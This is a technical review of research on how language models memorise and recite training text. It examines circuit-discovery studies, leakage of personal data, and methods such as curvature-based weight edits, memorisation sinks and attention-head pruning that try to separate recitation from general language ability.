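The Memorization Decision dataset is for finding the circuit that starts recitation. A typical clean prompt is "Kim Woon-sung (born) is a South Korean fencer". In the article, the next token is a full stop, but the model ranks "who" first. For the corrupted prompt, the researchers searched the passages the model had not memorised for a similar sentence after which it ranks the full stop first, and found "Seong Nak-gun (born) is a South Korean sprinter". They measured similarity with the model's own embeddings and chose sentences whose continuations were as far from recitation as possible.

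In the indirect-object task, as is usual, only the clean prompt produces the behaviour under study. Here the corrupted prompt produces the memorised token instead, so noising induces that token and denoising restores the model's own token. On average, the memorised token's logit was 1.36 below that of the model's own token on clean prompts and 4.32 above it on corrupted ones.

The Branch Comparison dataset is for studying how the model continues a memorised passage. Both prompts in a pair contain the same shortened text plus one more token, which is the article's token in the clean prompt and the model's own in the corrupted prompt. For an article about Fazalur Rehman, the clean prompt ends "is a Pakistani field", and the model continues with "hockey". The corrupted prompt ends "is a Pakistani politician", and the model continues with "who". The clean and corrupted prompts have their usual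 roles here, so noising blocks the memorised continuation and denoising recovers it. The model ranked the next memorised token first for 97% of clean prompts and 13% of corrupted ones.

### Circuit sizes

Lasy and colleagues ranked the edges with EAP-IG and used a binary search to find the smallest number of edges that reached 85% faithfulness. Their test patches the circuit's edges and leaves the other edges unpatched. Faithfulness is therefore the fraction of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs that this patching produces. For example, if patching moves the logit difference from −1.36 to 2.77 and the corrupted run reaches 4.32, faithfulness is (2.77 + 1.36)/(4.32 + 1.36), or 0.73.

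They tried several quantities both for ranking the edges and for measuring the result. In the table, "difference" means the logit of the memorised token minus the logit of the model's own token, and "accuracy" is the share of prompts for which a given token ranks first.

| Dataset and direction | Quantity used to rank edges | Quantity used to test the circuit | Edges | Share of all edges | Faithfulness |
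|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision, noising | difference | difference | 141 | 0.43% | 0.95 |
| Decision, noising | memorised logit | difference | 332 | 1.02% | 0.89 |
| Decision, noising | difference | memorised logit | 3,769 | 11.60% | 0.86 |
| Decision, noising | memorised logit | memorised logit | 1,923 | 5.92% | 0.89 |
| Decision, denoising | difference | own token's logit | 5,614 | 17.28% | 0.93 |
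| Decision, denoising | memorised logit | own token's logit | 1,923 | 5.92% | 0.94 |
| Branch, noising | memorised logit | memorised logit | 78 | 0.24% | 0.96 |
| Branch, noising | memorised logit | accuracy | 14 | 0.04% | 0.98 |
| Branch, denoising | memorised logit | memorised logit | 141 | 0.43% | 0.95 |
| Branch, denoising | memorised logit | accuracy | 14 | 0.04% | 1.00 |

The circuits range from 14 to 5,614 edges, and much of that range comes from the choice of test. With the same ranking of edges, 141 were enough to shift the balance between the two tokens in the Decision data, but raising the memorised token's own logit took 3,769. In the Branch data, switching from accuracy to logits increased the noising circuit from 14 edges to 78. Accuracy changes only when a different token becomes the most likely, so a patch can reach the target accuracy before the logits reach their target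 values.

Lasy and colleagues considered circuits with 5% or more of the edges too noisy to examine further. That rules out both denoising circuits for the Decision data, so the study has no compact circuit for restoring the model's own choice. They were also sceptical of the 14-edge circuit because it was so small, so they tested randomly chosen edges, which had faithfulness close to zero. This indicates that the discovered edges matter to the output, but the paper doesn't identify the heads and MLP layers they connect.

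### Testing each circuit on the other task

On the Branch data, noising the 141-edge Decision circuit cut accuracy on the memorised token from 97% to 13%, the same level as in the fully corrupted run. Denoising it raised accuracy from 13% to 69%, and denoising the 332-edge circuit raised it to 88%. The paper reports faithfulness scores of 0.99 and 1.00 for denoising, but these measure how often the model's own token stops being the top prediction. Applying the same formula to the return of the memorised token gives 0.66 and 0.89.

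The Branch circuits did worse on the Decision data. In the noising test, faithfulness was 0.41 with 14 edges, 0.59 with 78 and 0.73 with 141. In the denoising test, it was 0.53 at best. The 14-edge circuit lowered the logit of the model's own token from 9.40 to 8.06, when the target was 13.02. The paper lists this circuit's faithfulness as 0.38, but the formula gives −0.37.

Even the 0.41 is an overestimate. Noising those 14 edges put the memorised token 0.98 ahead of the model's own, but only because both logits fell and the logit of the model's own token fell further. The log-probability of the model's own token dropped from −5.55 to −21.82. The memorised token was less than one unit above it, so it had also become far less likely than before. Some third token must have been more likely than either, which a logit difference between the two can't show.

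The asymmetry between the two tasks is smaller than a comparison of the 141-edge and 14-edge circuits suggests. When both circuits have 141 edges, the Decision circuit has a noising score of 1.00 on Branch data, and the Branch circuit has a score of 0.73 on Decision data. The remaining gap may reflect the difficulty of the tasks. Branch pairs differ only in their last token, so a circuit passes if it carries information about that token to the output. Decision pairs differ in the person's name, the occupation and sometimes the wording, and a circuit has to transfer the effect of all of these. A circuit found on the harder Decision pairs might pass the easier Branch test even if starting and continuing a recitation were not separate mechanisms.

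### Transfer to code, email and web pages

Lasy and colleagues also made Branch pairs from three other parts of the Pile: GitHub code, the Enron email archive and Common Crawl, a collection of web pages. They didn't repeat the Decision task on these datasets because of the compute it required. The table shows how often the memorised token came first.

| | GitHub | Enron emails | Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
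| Clean prompt, no patching | 77.6% | 86.4% | 90.5% |
| Noising the 14-edge Branch circuit | 10.2% | 20.5% | 4.5% |
| Noising the 141-edge Decision circuit | 9.3% | 3.3% | 5.2% |
| Corrupted prompt, no patching | 9.9% | 19.6% | 5.2% |
| Denoising the 14-edge Branch circuit | 31.5% | 22.8% | 23.8% |
| Denoising the 141-edge Decision circuit | 50.0% | 51.5% | 47.4% |

Both circuits came from Wikipedia text, but their use in blocking memorisation transferred almost completely to other text. Noising either circuit brought the memorised token down to about the level of a fully corrupted run, or below it.

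The paper gives conflicting figures for how well inducing transferred. According to the main text, denoising the Branch circuit raised accuracy on Common Crawl from 5.2% to 23.8%, but the appendix gives 8.15% for the Branch circuit and 7.74% for the Decision circuit. The detailed results show that the main text is right. The appendix's figures come from the neighbouring column, which records how often the model's own token came first.

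With the correct figures, the circuits' ability to induce memorisation transferred to other kinds of text better than the paper's conclusion implies. The Branch circuit did poorly, especially on emails, where it recovered only 5% of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. But the Decision circuit recovered 59% of the gap on GitHub, 48% on emails and 49% on Common Crawl, compared with 66% on Wikipedia. Lasy and colleagues infer that different kinds of text may have distinct mechanisms for inducing memorisation, but a drop from 66% to between 48% and 59% is modest evidence for that.

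Preventing one particular token is easier than producing one, and much of the success at blocking the memorised text may just be damage. If noising switched the model cleanly from the memorised text to its own, the model's own token would come first about as often as in the corrupted run, which was 82% of the time on Common Crawl. After noising the 14-edge circuit, it came first only 18% of the time. The memorised token came first in at most another 4.5% of cases, so in more than three quarters of cases the model produced neither.

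All of these results come from one model with 125 million parameters. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, studied six model families, with models of up to 32 billion parameters, but they examined single attention heads instead of circuits. They replaced one head's output at a time with the average of the other heads in its layer and measured how much the recitation changed. They then compared the most important fifth of the heads across passages. The average overlap was 58% to 97% within one kind of text, depending on the model, and 14% to 52% between two kinds, compared with about 11% by chance. In OLMo3-32B, about 1.4% of heads were in the top fifth for every kind of text, while Pythia-12B had no such heads.

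This is consistent with partial transfer, in which domains share a few components but many others are specific to one domain. The GPT-Neo circuits may also not carry over to other models, because Chen and colleagues found that the important heads sit in similar layers within a model family but in different layers across families. Two problems weaken the evidence. The ablations covered only memorised passages, so a head that matters in every domain may be one the model needs for all text. The importance score, as printed, also counts the tokens that the ablation leaves unchanged, which would rank the heads in reverse and is presumably a slip in the formula.

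### Zero and mean ablation

In another check, Lasy and colleagues replaced the activations on the circuits' edges with zeros or averages instead of values from the paired prompt. They report that both circuits did badly, which they attribute to activations outside the range the model normally processes.

For the Decision circuit, patching from the paired prompt had moved the logit difference from −1.36 to 4.1. Patching with zeros moved it to 1.04, with averages over the corrupted prompts to 2.22, and with averages over the clean prompts to 2.36. The last result is surprising because the model prefers its own token on clean prompts, so averaging over them should not favour the memorised one. Yet it moved the difference about two-thirds of the way to the corrupted value. One possible explanation is that these edges normally carry evidence for the model's own token, such as "who", and averaging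 over many prompts weakens that evidence enough for the full stop to score higher. If so, part of the circuit's effect comes from removing evidence for the model's own token.

Ablating the 14-edge Branch circuit disrupted next-token prediction whether or not the model was reciting. On clean prompts, the memorised token ranked first in at most 0.05% of cases. On corrupted prompts, the model's own token ranked first in at most 0.15% of cases, compared with 94.5% without intervention. These edges therefore seem to carry something the model also needs for ordinary prediction, perhaps the identity of the latest token.

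### Retrieval or a preference for a full stop

A more basic problem with the Decision dataset is that the model doesn't recite anything in either half of a pair. On the clean prompt about the fencer, it diverges from the memorised text. The corrupted prompt about the sprinter comes from a passage the model never memorised, so the full stop there is an ordinary prediction. Patching from the corrupted prompt to the clean one transfers whatever makes the model end a sentence after "sprinter". The resulting circuit may favour a full stop over "who" and have no role in retrieval.

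The same doubt applies to Branch pairs, since a model needs no memory of Fazalur Rehman's article to follow "Pakistani field" with "hockey". The passages may also be less memorised than they seem. Every dataset example that the paper prints is a short, formulaic biography, mostly of an athlete, and Wikipedia has many of these with nearly the same wording. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, separate text that a model recites after seeing many copies from text that it reconstructs from a general pattern. A model can reconstruct a passage perfectly without having seen it in training. Their automatic test for reconstruction detects only repeated phrases and counting sequences, so it would miss biographies, but they acknowledge that any stereotyped pattern could allow reconstruction.

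A control using only non-memorised text would settle the question for the Decision circuit. The experimenter would pair prompts after which the model ranks "who" first with prompts after which it ranks a full stop first, matching the original pairs in similarity and in the model's confidence, and then noise the same 141 edges. If the preference shifted as strongly as before, the circuit would be one for choosing between the two tokens. If the edges had much less effect on these pairs than on prompts on the verge of recitation, that would be good evidence of a role in retrieval. The roughly 16 million Wikipedia passages in the study could easily supply the prompts.

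Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro list a control of this kind, a comparison with non-memorised text "matched for predictability", among the experiments missing from their work on pruning heads. They found that in Pythia-2.8B the most likely token led the runner-up by 8.79 logits on memorised text and by 2.01 on other text. With a difference that large, an experiment that compares memorised with non-memorised text may mostly be comparing confident predictions with uncertain ones.

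Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, offer a way to identify the tokens that depend on memory. They compare the model with a reference model that knows the same kind of text but has had less exposure to the passages in question. For token $x_t$ the signal is

$$\omega_t = \log \frac{P(x_t)}{Q(x_t)}$$

where $P(x_t)$ is the probability that the model gives the token after the preceding text, and $Q(x_t)$ is the probability that the reference model gives it. Suppose the training data contains "Alice's phone number is 555-0142". Both models expect "is" after "phone number", so the signal there is near zero. Only the exposed model expects the digits, so the signal there is large.

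Zhang and colleagues tested this on pairs of models that differed in whether their training data included certain sequences. Scores from one pair of Pythia-2.8B models predicted which tokens became much more likely in Pythia-6.9B through exposure, with an accuracy of 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's confidence alone scored 0.48. For the fencer, one would compare the full stop's probability under GPT-Neo with its probability under a similar model not trained on the article. If the two were about equal, the full stop would not be a memorised token in any useful sense.

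Editing experiments can include a similar check for side effects. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) changed the outgoing weights of a few MLP neurons to stop a model from reproducing a passage. They then tested whether the model could still produce the same tokens in other contexts that required them. In OLMo-7B, five edits per passage damaged 19% of these predictions, and twenty edits damaged 53%. With five edits, scores on general benchmarks changed by less than 0.4 percentage points, so the usual checks would not have revealed the damage. Lasy and colleagues did not run an equivalent test, such as noising the circuit on ordinary sentences that should end in a full stop.

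### The trigger-and-storage hypothesis

Lasy and colleagues suggest that a compact trigger circuit controls when a model uses memorised content, while the content itself is spread through the model. The trigger would be easy to disrupt and the stored text hard to change, so they propose that safeguards target the trigger.

Lasy and colleagues base their argument for spread-out storage on the gradient study of GPT-Neo, which they read as evidence that memorised passages are hard to modify even when the experimenter targets the most relevant 0.1% of weights. But that study did remove memorised text by tuning those weights, and only found it harder to overwrite the text with something else. The tasks were also very different, since Lasy and colleagues needed to change one token, whereas overwriting a paragraph means changing dozens.

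At a divergence point, the experimenter can restart the recitation by adding the article's next token to the prompt. The model then predicts the following memorised token 97% of the time. This complicates the case for a trigger circuit, because whether the model recites may depend on whether that token is in the text, however it got there. Any circuit that makes the token, here a full stop, more likely will therefore look like a trigger. Letting the patched model generate the rest of the passage wouldn't settle the question, since the passage would follow the full stop in any case.

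Recitation could still depend on a compact trigger, even though Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro suppressed it by pruning different sets of heads. In GPT-2 XL, they removed 729 of the 1,200 heads, chosen so that the model's predictions on Wikipedia text would not get worse. The number of passages the model recited from a 16-token prompt fell from 5,590 to 315, while its perplexity on the Wikipedia text improved slightly. Pruning on this scale would break almost any small mechanism. If a trigger consisted of five heads, and the pruning chose heads without regard to it, all five would survive less than 1% of the time. Removing 729 heads at random reduced recitation further, to 140 passages, but raised perplexity from 10 to 147.

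Hakimi and colleagues tested safeguards more directly by comparing edits at different positions in a memorised continuation, with at most five edits per passage. When they edited at the first content word, 64% of the passages could still be recovered by at least one of 21 attempts with different ways of choosing tokens. Editing at the position with the largest predicted effect lowered this to 50%, and distributing the edits over several positions, chosen one after another, lowered it to 24%. Position matters partly because their method works better on some tokens than on others, and the first content word is not necessarily a divergence point. Still, blocking only the start of a passage seems to be a weak defence, because a model that samples its words may produce the blocked token anyway and then return to the memorised text.

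### Circuits for leaked personal data

Personal data is a natural application of these methods, because a single memorised name can do harm. Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025), in *PATCH*, fine-tuned six models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models were three sizes of GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B and two Qwen3 models, ranging from 117 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers looked for circuits behind leaked names, locations and what they call race, which in their examples is nationality.

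For each kind of personal information, Hughes and colleagues took 1,000 pieces of text and swapped the personal detail for another of the same type, changing "The appellant was arrested in Berlin" to "The appellant was arrested in New York", for example. They scored the edges with EAP-IG, and the resulting circuits had faithfulness above 75%, a lower standard than the 85% that Lasy and colleagues required. The circuits for different kinds of information shared 54% to 96% of their important nodes but only 23% to 50% of their important edges. Hughes and colleagues then selected the edges that scored in the top 5% or 1% in all three circuits and set them to zero or to an average value.

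To measure leakage, they drew 10,000 samples of 256 tokens from each model, starting from an empty prompt. Recall is the share of the personal details in the training data that appeared in the samples. Precision is the share of the personal details in the samples that came from the training data. They excluded details that the original model produced before fine-tuning.

According to the results section, the edits reduced recall by 80% to 86%. In GPT-2 Medium it fell from 8.5% to 1.2%, and in GPT-2 Large from about 11% to 1.8%. The abstract gives a reduction of only "up to 65%", which doesn't match these figures. Perplexity on the court cases rose by about one point, for example from 9 to 10 in GPT-2 Medium. An earlier method that switches off individual neurons reduced recall in GPT-2 Medium only to 4.5%. Hughes and colleagues also combined their edits with differential privacy, which adds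 noise during training to limit the influence of any one example. This brought recall below 1% in all six models but greatly increased perplexity, which in GPT-2 Small was 19.5, compared with 10.3 for the unprotected model.

The objection to the Decision circuit applies here too. Swapping Berlin for New York finds edges that distinguish one place from another, and a model needs such edges whether or not it has memorised the case. The small rise in perplexity doesn't rule out broad damage to the handling of names and places. By the paper's counts, the three kinds of detail occur less than once per hundred words. A rise in perplexity from 9 to 10 adds ln(10/9), or about 0.1, to the average loss per token. If all of that increase fell on one token in a hundred, the loss on each of those tokens would rise by about 10, making the right name thousands of times less likely.

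The fall in precision is better evidence that the edits affect memory. In Llama-3.2-1B, precision fell from 60% to 0.5%, so the edited model still produced personal details, but almost none came from the training data. We would expect this if the edits disrupted recall of particular people and places, but it could also happen if the model could no longer form plausible names at all. The published scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

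*Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (2026) identifies a single direction in activation space instead of a circuit. Adding this direction while the model generates text makes it produce more personally identifiable information across many prompts, and suppressing it reduces leakage. The direction works best in the layers closest to the input. Because the method finds it without using real personal data, the direction may represent writing personal details in general more than recalling true ones.

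*Prune the Leaky Neurons* (2026) looks for individual neurons and controls for memorisation by keeping only the records for which the fine-tuned model ranks the true name or other detail first and the original model does not. This removes details that the original model could already guess. The same filter would limit the examples in PATCH's circuit search to details that the model had learned from the court cases.

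## Whether memorisation can be separated from general language ability

An engineer who wants to stop a model from reciting private or copyrighted text also wants it to keep writing well and answering questions. Whether both are possible depends on three claims that are easy to confuse. Memorisation is localised if a few components account for it. It is separable if one can take it away without harming the model's other abilities. It is removable in practice if nobody can then recover the text with a different prompt or way of choosing tokens.

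Localising memorisation, separating it from general language ability and erasing the memorised text are different results, and none guarantees another. An early attention head might be essential to both recitation and ordinary prediction, so memorisation would be localised but not separable. An edit spread over millions of weights might stop recitation and harm nothing else, which would show that memorisation can be separable without being localised. Removing the head or editing the weights might also only disrupt the model's usual way of retrieving the text, in which case a longer prompt could still recover it.

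### The case against a separate mechanism

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, argued that recitation has no mechanism of its own. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. Models memorise more as they get better at language in general, and they memorise ordinary text more readily than scrambled text.
2. No single internal state holds a whole passage. What triggers the recitation is a set of states, spread over several prompt tokens, that encode high-level features more than exact words.
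3. A model that has never seen the passage performs much of the same computation.
4. Methods for deleting a passage leave it recoverable or damage the model.

They conclude that a model partly reconstructs a memorised passage with the features it uses for all text, so removing the passage without degrading the model will be very difficult.

Testing this requires two models that differ only in whether they were trained on a given text. Huang and colleagues continued training two copies of a published Pythia checkpoint on the same data, but for one copy, the treatment model, they replaced a sequence with a new passage at regular intervals. The control model was trained only on the original data. The 100 new passages, of 256 tokens each, came from sources that postdate the Pile. Another 100 passages contained the same tokens in random order.

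Given the same number of exposures, later checkpoints memorised longer stretches than earlier ones. The 2.8B model memorised more from 20 exposures than the 160M model did from 40. Nearly every checkpoint also memorised the original passages better than the shuffled ones. So language ability helps a model to memorise, but these results don't show where the memorised text is stored. A model might still be able to lose the text without losing language ability, just as a person can forget a French poem without forgetting any French.

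Memorisation develops alongside general language ability during training. Eichin and colleagues found that by training step 10,000, Pythia-1B already predicted the right token at more than 80% of positions in the passages it would end up memorising. Its score on a test of basic grammar first levelled off at about the same time.

To find out what sets off a recitation, Huang and colleagues patched the treatment model while it recited. They replaced the residual stream at one prompt token and one layer with its value from an unrelated text, and checked whether the model still produced the next memorised token. Let $p_l$ be the share of interventions at location $l$ after which it did. The token's dependence on the prompt is then

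$$d_t = 1-\min_l p_l$$

which is 1 if some location in the prompt is indispensable and 0 if no single location matters. (The paper prints a maximum, but its description of the score only fits a minimum.)

The recitation depended less on the prompt as it went on. Some tokens depended mainly on nearby words in the passage, as a closing bracket depends on the opening one. Where the prompt did matter, its influence often passed through the middle layers, and replacing a prompt word with a synonym sometimes left the recitation intact. This is the evidence for calling the trigger abstract and distributed.

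But a token can be independent of the prompt and still depend on memory, because once a model has produced half a passage, that half is in its context and can cue the rest. Changing one location at a time also misses redundancy. If two prompt tokens carry the same cue, each will look unnecessary.

The control model gives more direct evidence. It correctly predicted about a quarter of the memorised tokens without ever having seen the passages. For the remaining tokens, Huang and colleagues transplanted activations from the treatment model into the control model and computed, for each MLP or attention layer,

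$$R=\frac{p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}}-p_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{out}}$ is how often the control model produces the memorised token when it receives that layer's output from the treatment model. $p_{\text{in}}$ is how often it does so when it receives only the layer's input and computes the output with its own weights, and $p_{\text{none}}$ is how often it does so when it receives neither. If $R$ is 1, the control model produces the memorised token as often with its own layer as with the layer that had a chance to learn the passage.

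In most layers $R$ was above 0.5, which Huang and colleagues read as a sign of shared computation. However, the two models started from the same checkpoint and were trained separately only briefly, so most layers would score highly even if only a few stored the memorised information. The MLPs in layers 1 and 3 and the attention in layers 1 and 4 scored only about 0.3, and Huang and colleagues accept that these probably store memorised information. The result therefore fits partial localisation in the lower layers about as well as it fits the paper's conclusion.

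Huang and colleagues ran their stress tests, the most practical part of the argument, on GPT-Neo 125M. They used three methods to make the model forget a passage: training all the weights against it, Stoehr and colleagues' sparse tuning of 0.1% of the weights, and Chang and colleagues' neuron pruning. For each passage, they then tried about 1,000 variants of the original prompt, made by cutting its opening, extending it by up to 20 tokens of the passage, or replacing words with similar ones.

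For the two tuning methods, the share of passages that the model recited in full rose from 22% with the original prompt to 56% with the best variant. For many passages, tuning the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients had stopped the original prompt from producing the text without removing the text from the model. Neuron pruning was more robust, with the longest match rising from 4 to 14 tokens on average, but the pruned model often repeated itself. Taking the best of 1,000 prompts is bound to raise the score, but it is the right measure if the concern is that someone will extract the text. The failure of three methods is weak evidence that the task itself is difficult, and later work has challenged that inference.

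### Removing weight directions with low curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire separated recitation from some abilities but not others in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (October 2025). They sorted parts of a model's weights by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction.

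For a single memorised passage the curvature is high, because a small change in the wrong direction ruins the recitation. But each passage has its own sensitive directions. If 1,000 passages each have one direction with a curvature of 100 for that passage and 0 for the others, each of those directions has an average curvature of only 0.1. A direction that all the passages share, with a curvature of 1 for each, averages 1. Sorting directions by average curvature therefore puts shared mechanisms at the top and memories of particular passages near the bottom.

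The method estimates average curvature for an MLP weight matrix $W$ from about 20 million tokens of text. It records how the inputs to the matrix vary together, which gives directions $v_j$ with strengths $\mu_j$, and does the same for the gradients at its output, which gives directions $u_i$ with strengths $\lambda_i$. The matrix is then a sum of simple pieces:

$$W=\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij}=u_i^\top W v_j$$

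The piece for $i$ and $j$ has an estimated curvature of $\lambda_i\mu_j$. In three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, Merullo and colleagues kept the highest-curvature pieces that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. The method needs a list of passages to forget only for choosing which layers to edit.

| OLMo-2 7B | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% |
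| Memorised historical quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| Perplexity on ordinary text | 19.04 | 22.84 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Trivia questions from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Trivia questions with a source text supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Evaluating true/false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |

After the edit, the model's logical reasoning held up and in places improved, but its arithmetic and factual recall got worse. On one maths problem the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Recall dropped most for rare facts. Accuracy on who runs which company fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on the most common kinds of fact barely changed. The researchers can't say whether arithmetic depends on memorised sums or on precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. In either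 case, the edit separates recitation from reasoning over supplied information, but it also lowers the maths score by a third.

The edit's success supports the curvature theory less than it appears to, because a cruder edit did about as well. The cruder edit dropped the smallest components of the matrices in one layer without using curvature data. It left 3.0% of the training passages and 17.5% of the quotations intact, with a perplexity of 22.49. In the 1B model, however, the curvature edit was clearly better at removing quotations, leaving 27.7% compared with 39.6% for the cruder edit.

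Exact matching also exaggerates the forgetting. Given the opening words of the first Harry Potter book, the edited 7B model inserted "London" after "Privet Drive", then continued the original sentence. If a quarter of the tokens are allowed to differ, 23.8% of the quotations still counted as memorised.

Merullo and colleagues also reran the position-shifting stress test, and the average match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They call their method more robust than the older tuning methods, whose matches grew by 13 to 16 tokens. But the match still doubled, which is no better than the older methods in proportional terms. They do not claim to have fully removed the memories.

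### Confining memorisation during training

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) agree that ordinary training entangles memorisation with language ability. They trained small models on simple children's stories and repeated 100 of the stories 128 times. In a second version, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. Deleting neurons to remove the random strings damaged the model less than deleting neurons to remove the natural stories. Tests that rely on random strings may therefore make removal look easier than it is.

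The proposed remedy is to change how the model is trained. An obvious approach is to let repeated text update only one set of neurons, the memorisation neurons, and let all other text update only the rest. This produced a worse model even before any neurons were deleted, because most neurons never learned from the repeated text. Deleting the memorisation neurons made the model worse still, because the other neurons had adapted to their presence.

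In the small-scale experiments on memorisation sinks, 70% of the MLP neurons are active for every training sequence and the other 30% form a pool. Each sequence has an identifier that switches on the same part of the pool every time the sequence appears. All sequences update the shared neurons, so anything useful for many texts builds up there. Training on other text tends to gradually erase changes in the shared neurons that help with only one sequence. Such changes last longer in the pool, because the neurons assigned to that sequence are switched off for most others. After training, the experimenter deletes the pool.

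Ghosal and colleagues tested this on models of 360M and 1.7B parameters, trained mostly on web text with some repeated stories. Deleting the pool closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on unseen ones. Loss on unseen stories stayed about the same as after standard training, though it rose more in smaller models. They did not report the effect on arithmetic or factual recall, the abilities that the curvature edit damaged. Some of the gap remained, so the shared neurons still stored some memorised text. Resistance to deliberate extraction is still untested.

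The method also depends on recognising repeats. It still worked when 10% of the identifiers were inconsistent, but much less well at 50%, which matters for web data because it is full of near-copies. It also can't be applied to a model that is already trained. Still, it weakens the idea that entanglement is inevitable. The entanglement Huang and colleagues observed may be a property of standard training more than of language models themselves.

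### Pruning most of the attention heads

In October 2026, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro reported that a model trained in the standard way can lose most of its attention heads, and most of its recitation with them, without getting worse at predicting Wikipedia text. They froze the model's weights and gave every head a gate that is either open or shut. Training the gates minimised

$$\max(0,\;L_{\text{gated}}-L_{\text{orig}})+\lambda\sum_{h}\sigma(\alpha_h)$$

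where the first term penalises any rise in loss on the benchmark text and the second charges for each open gate ($\sigma(\alpha_h)$ is close to 1 when head $h$ is open). They then zeroed the heads with shut gates. One set of gates used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and another used LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. For comparison, they removed the same number of heads at random. The table counts sequences recited from 32-token prompts.

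| Model and benchmark | Heads removed | Benchmark score: original / pruned / random | Sequences recited: original / pruned / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, WikiText perplexity | 729 of 1,200 | 10.08 / 9.16 / 146.82 | 5,540 / 473 / 330 |
| GPT-2 XL, LAMBADA accuracy | 558 of 1,200 | 61.3% / 61.5% / 20.1% | 5,540 / 1,133 / 330 |
| Pythia-2.8B, WikiText perplexity | 396 of 1,024 | 7.56 / 7.32 / 18.30 | 20,000 / 2,875 / 4,326 |
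| Pythia-2.8B, LAMBADA accuracy | 249 of 1,024 | 74.9% / 75.4% / 36.2% | 20,000 / 6,995 / 7,326 |
| Pythia-6.9B, WikiText perplexity | 374 of 1,024 | 6.90 / 6.73 / 17.20 | 20,000 / 3,500 / 4,751 |
| Pythia-6.9B, LAMBADA accuracy | 244 of 1,024 | 78.1% / 77.6% / 41.0% | 20,000 / 7,222 / 7,503 |

The random results for GPT-2 XL are identical in both rows, and at other prompt lengths too, even though the number of heads differs. At least one set is probably a copying error.

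Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that memorisation is spread across the attention heads, because the two benchmarks led to different sets of heads and both suppressed recitation. However, the larger sets suppressed it more, and the sets may overlap a lot. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, and its two sets contain 729 and 558 of them, so they must share at least 87. The paper doesn't report how many they actually share. A few heads that matter for recitation could be in both.

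This seems to show that recitation is fragile rather than separable. Random pruning suppressed recitation to a broadly similar extent, so the choice of heads made a huge difference to the benchmark but much less to recitation. Exact matching adds to the fragility because a single error makes a sequence fail. In GPT-2 XL, 8.5% of the sequences survived, a figure that independent errors at about 7% of positions could alone produce.

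The evidence that language ability survived is also narrow. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro tested each pruned model only on the kind of text they had used to choose the heads. A GPT-2 XL that predicts Wikipedia articles well with 39% of its heads might do badly at factual recall or at using a long context, and they list both as untested.

There is some evidence that pruning affects memorised text more than other text. The most likely token's lead over the runner-up fell from 7.68 to 3.86 logits on memorised text, but only from 2.02 to 1.76 on other text. Heads that put more than 95% of their attention on a single token were 1.76 times as common on memorised text as on other text before pruning, and 1.32 times as common afterwards. The proposed explanation is that many heads attend to the same earlier token and jointly produce a very confident prediction, which weakens as heads are removed.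 The paper calls this explanation correlational because concentration, agreement between heads and confidence all fell together. Pruning might weaken all confident predictions, whether or not the text is memorised.

The opposite result, an edit that ruins ordinary prediction but leaves recitation intact, would help to rule out the possibility that recitation is merely more fragile. Neuropsychologists face the same problem when a brain injury impairs one ability and spares another, since the impaired ability may simply be more demanding. They look for a second patient with the reverse pattern.

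### Text the model could have guessed

Some of the entanglement may come from the definition of memorisation, which also counts passages that a model could have guessed. Any edit that stops a model from writing those passages also makes it worse at prediction.

Prashanth and colleagues divide memorised text into recited, reconstructed and recollected text. Recollected text has at most five copies in the training data and follows no repeating or counting pattern. It looks like the purest case of memory, and its share of memorised sequences grew from 4.5% in a 70M model to 11.3% in a 12B model.

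Huang and colleagues doubt that models memorise text after only a few exposures. They inspected sequences that Pythia-6.9B had apparently memorised despite their rarity. Of these, 54% followed templates, 21% were variants of other text, 17% continued patterns such as number sequences, and 8% combined common phrases according to a rule in the prompt. A checkpoint from before a sequence appeared in training could often already write it or something close. When they showed the same model a new passage once, in a batch of 128, it could then reproduce only about 12 tokens.

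*Guess or Recall?* looks for these categories inside the model by training small image-recognition networks to classify passages using maps of Pythia's attention weights. With the categories from Prashanth and colleagues, the networks did worst on recollection, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100%) of 64.7%. A simpler division into non-memorised, guessed and recalled text raised the lowest score to 89.0%. A passage counts as guessed if it follows a template or if its continuation overlaps heavily with the prompt.

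A classifier distinguished guessed passages by their attention patterns in the lower layers, and recalled ones by attention to the last few tokens in the top layers. This could explain why Stoehr and colleagues found an important head in such an early layer of GPT-Neo, because 54% of the passages in their dataset are code, which is often guessable. But the evidence is indirect, because it concerns what the classifier relies on, and the researchers did not ablate any part of the language model. Part of the result may also follow from how the categories are defined. Text that repeats its own prompt leaves diagonal stripes in the attention maps, and a classifier can detect those whether or not the model has memorised anything.

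The overlap rule also misses text that is guessable for other reasons, such as a formulaic biography of an athlete. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) addresses some of these cases with the ratio

$$\frac{P(s\mid p)}{P(s)}$$

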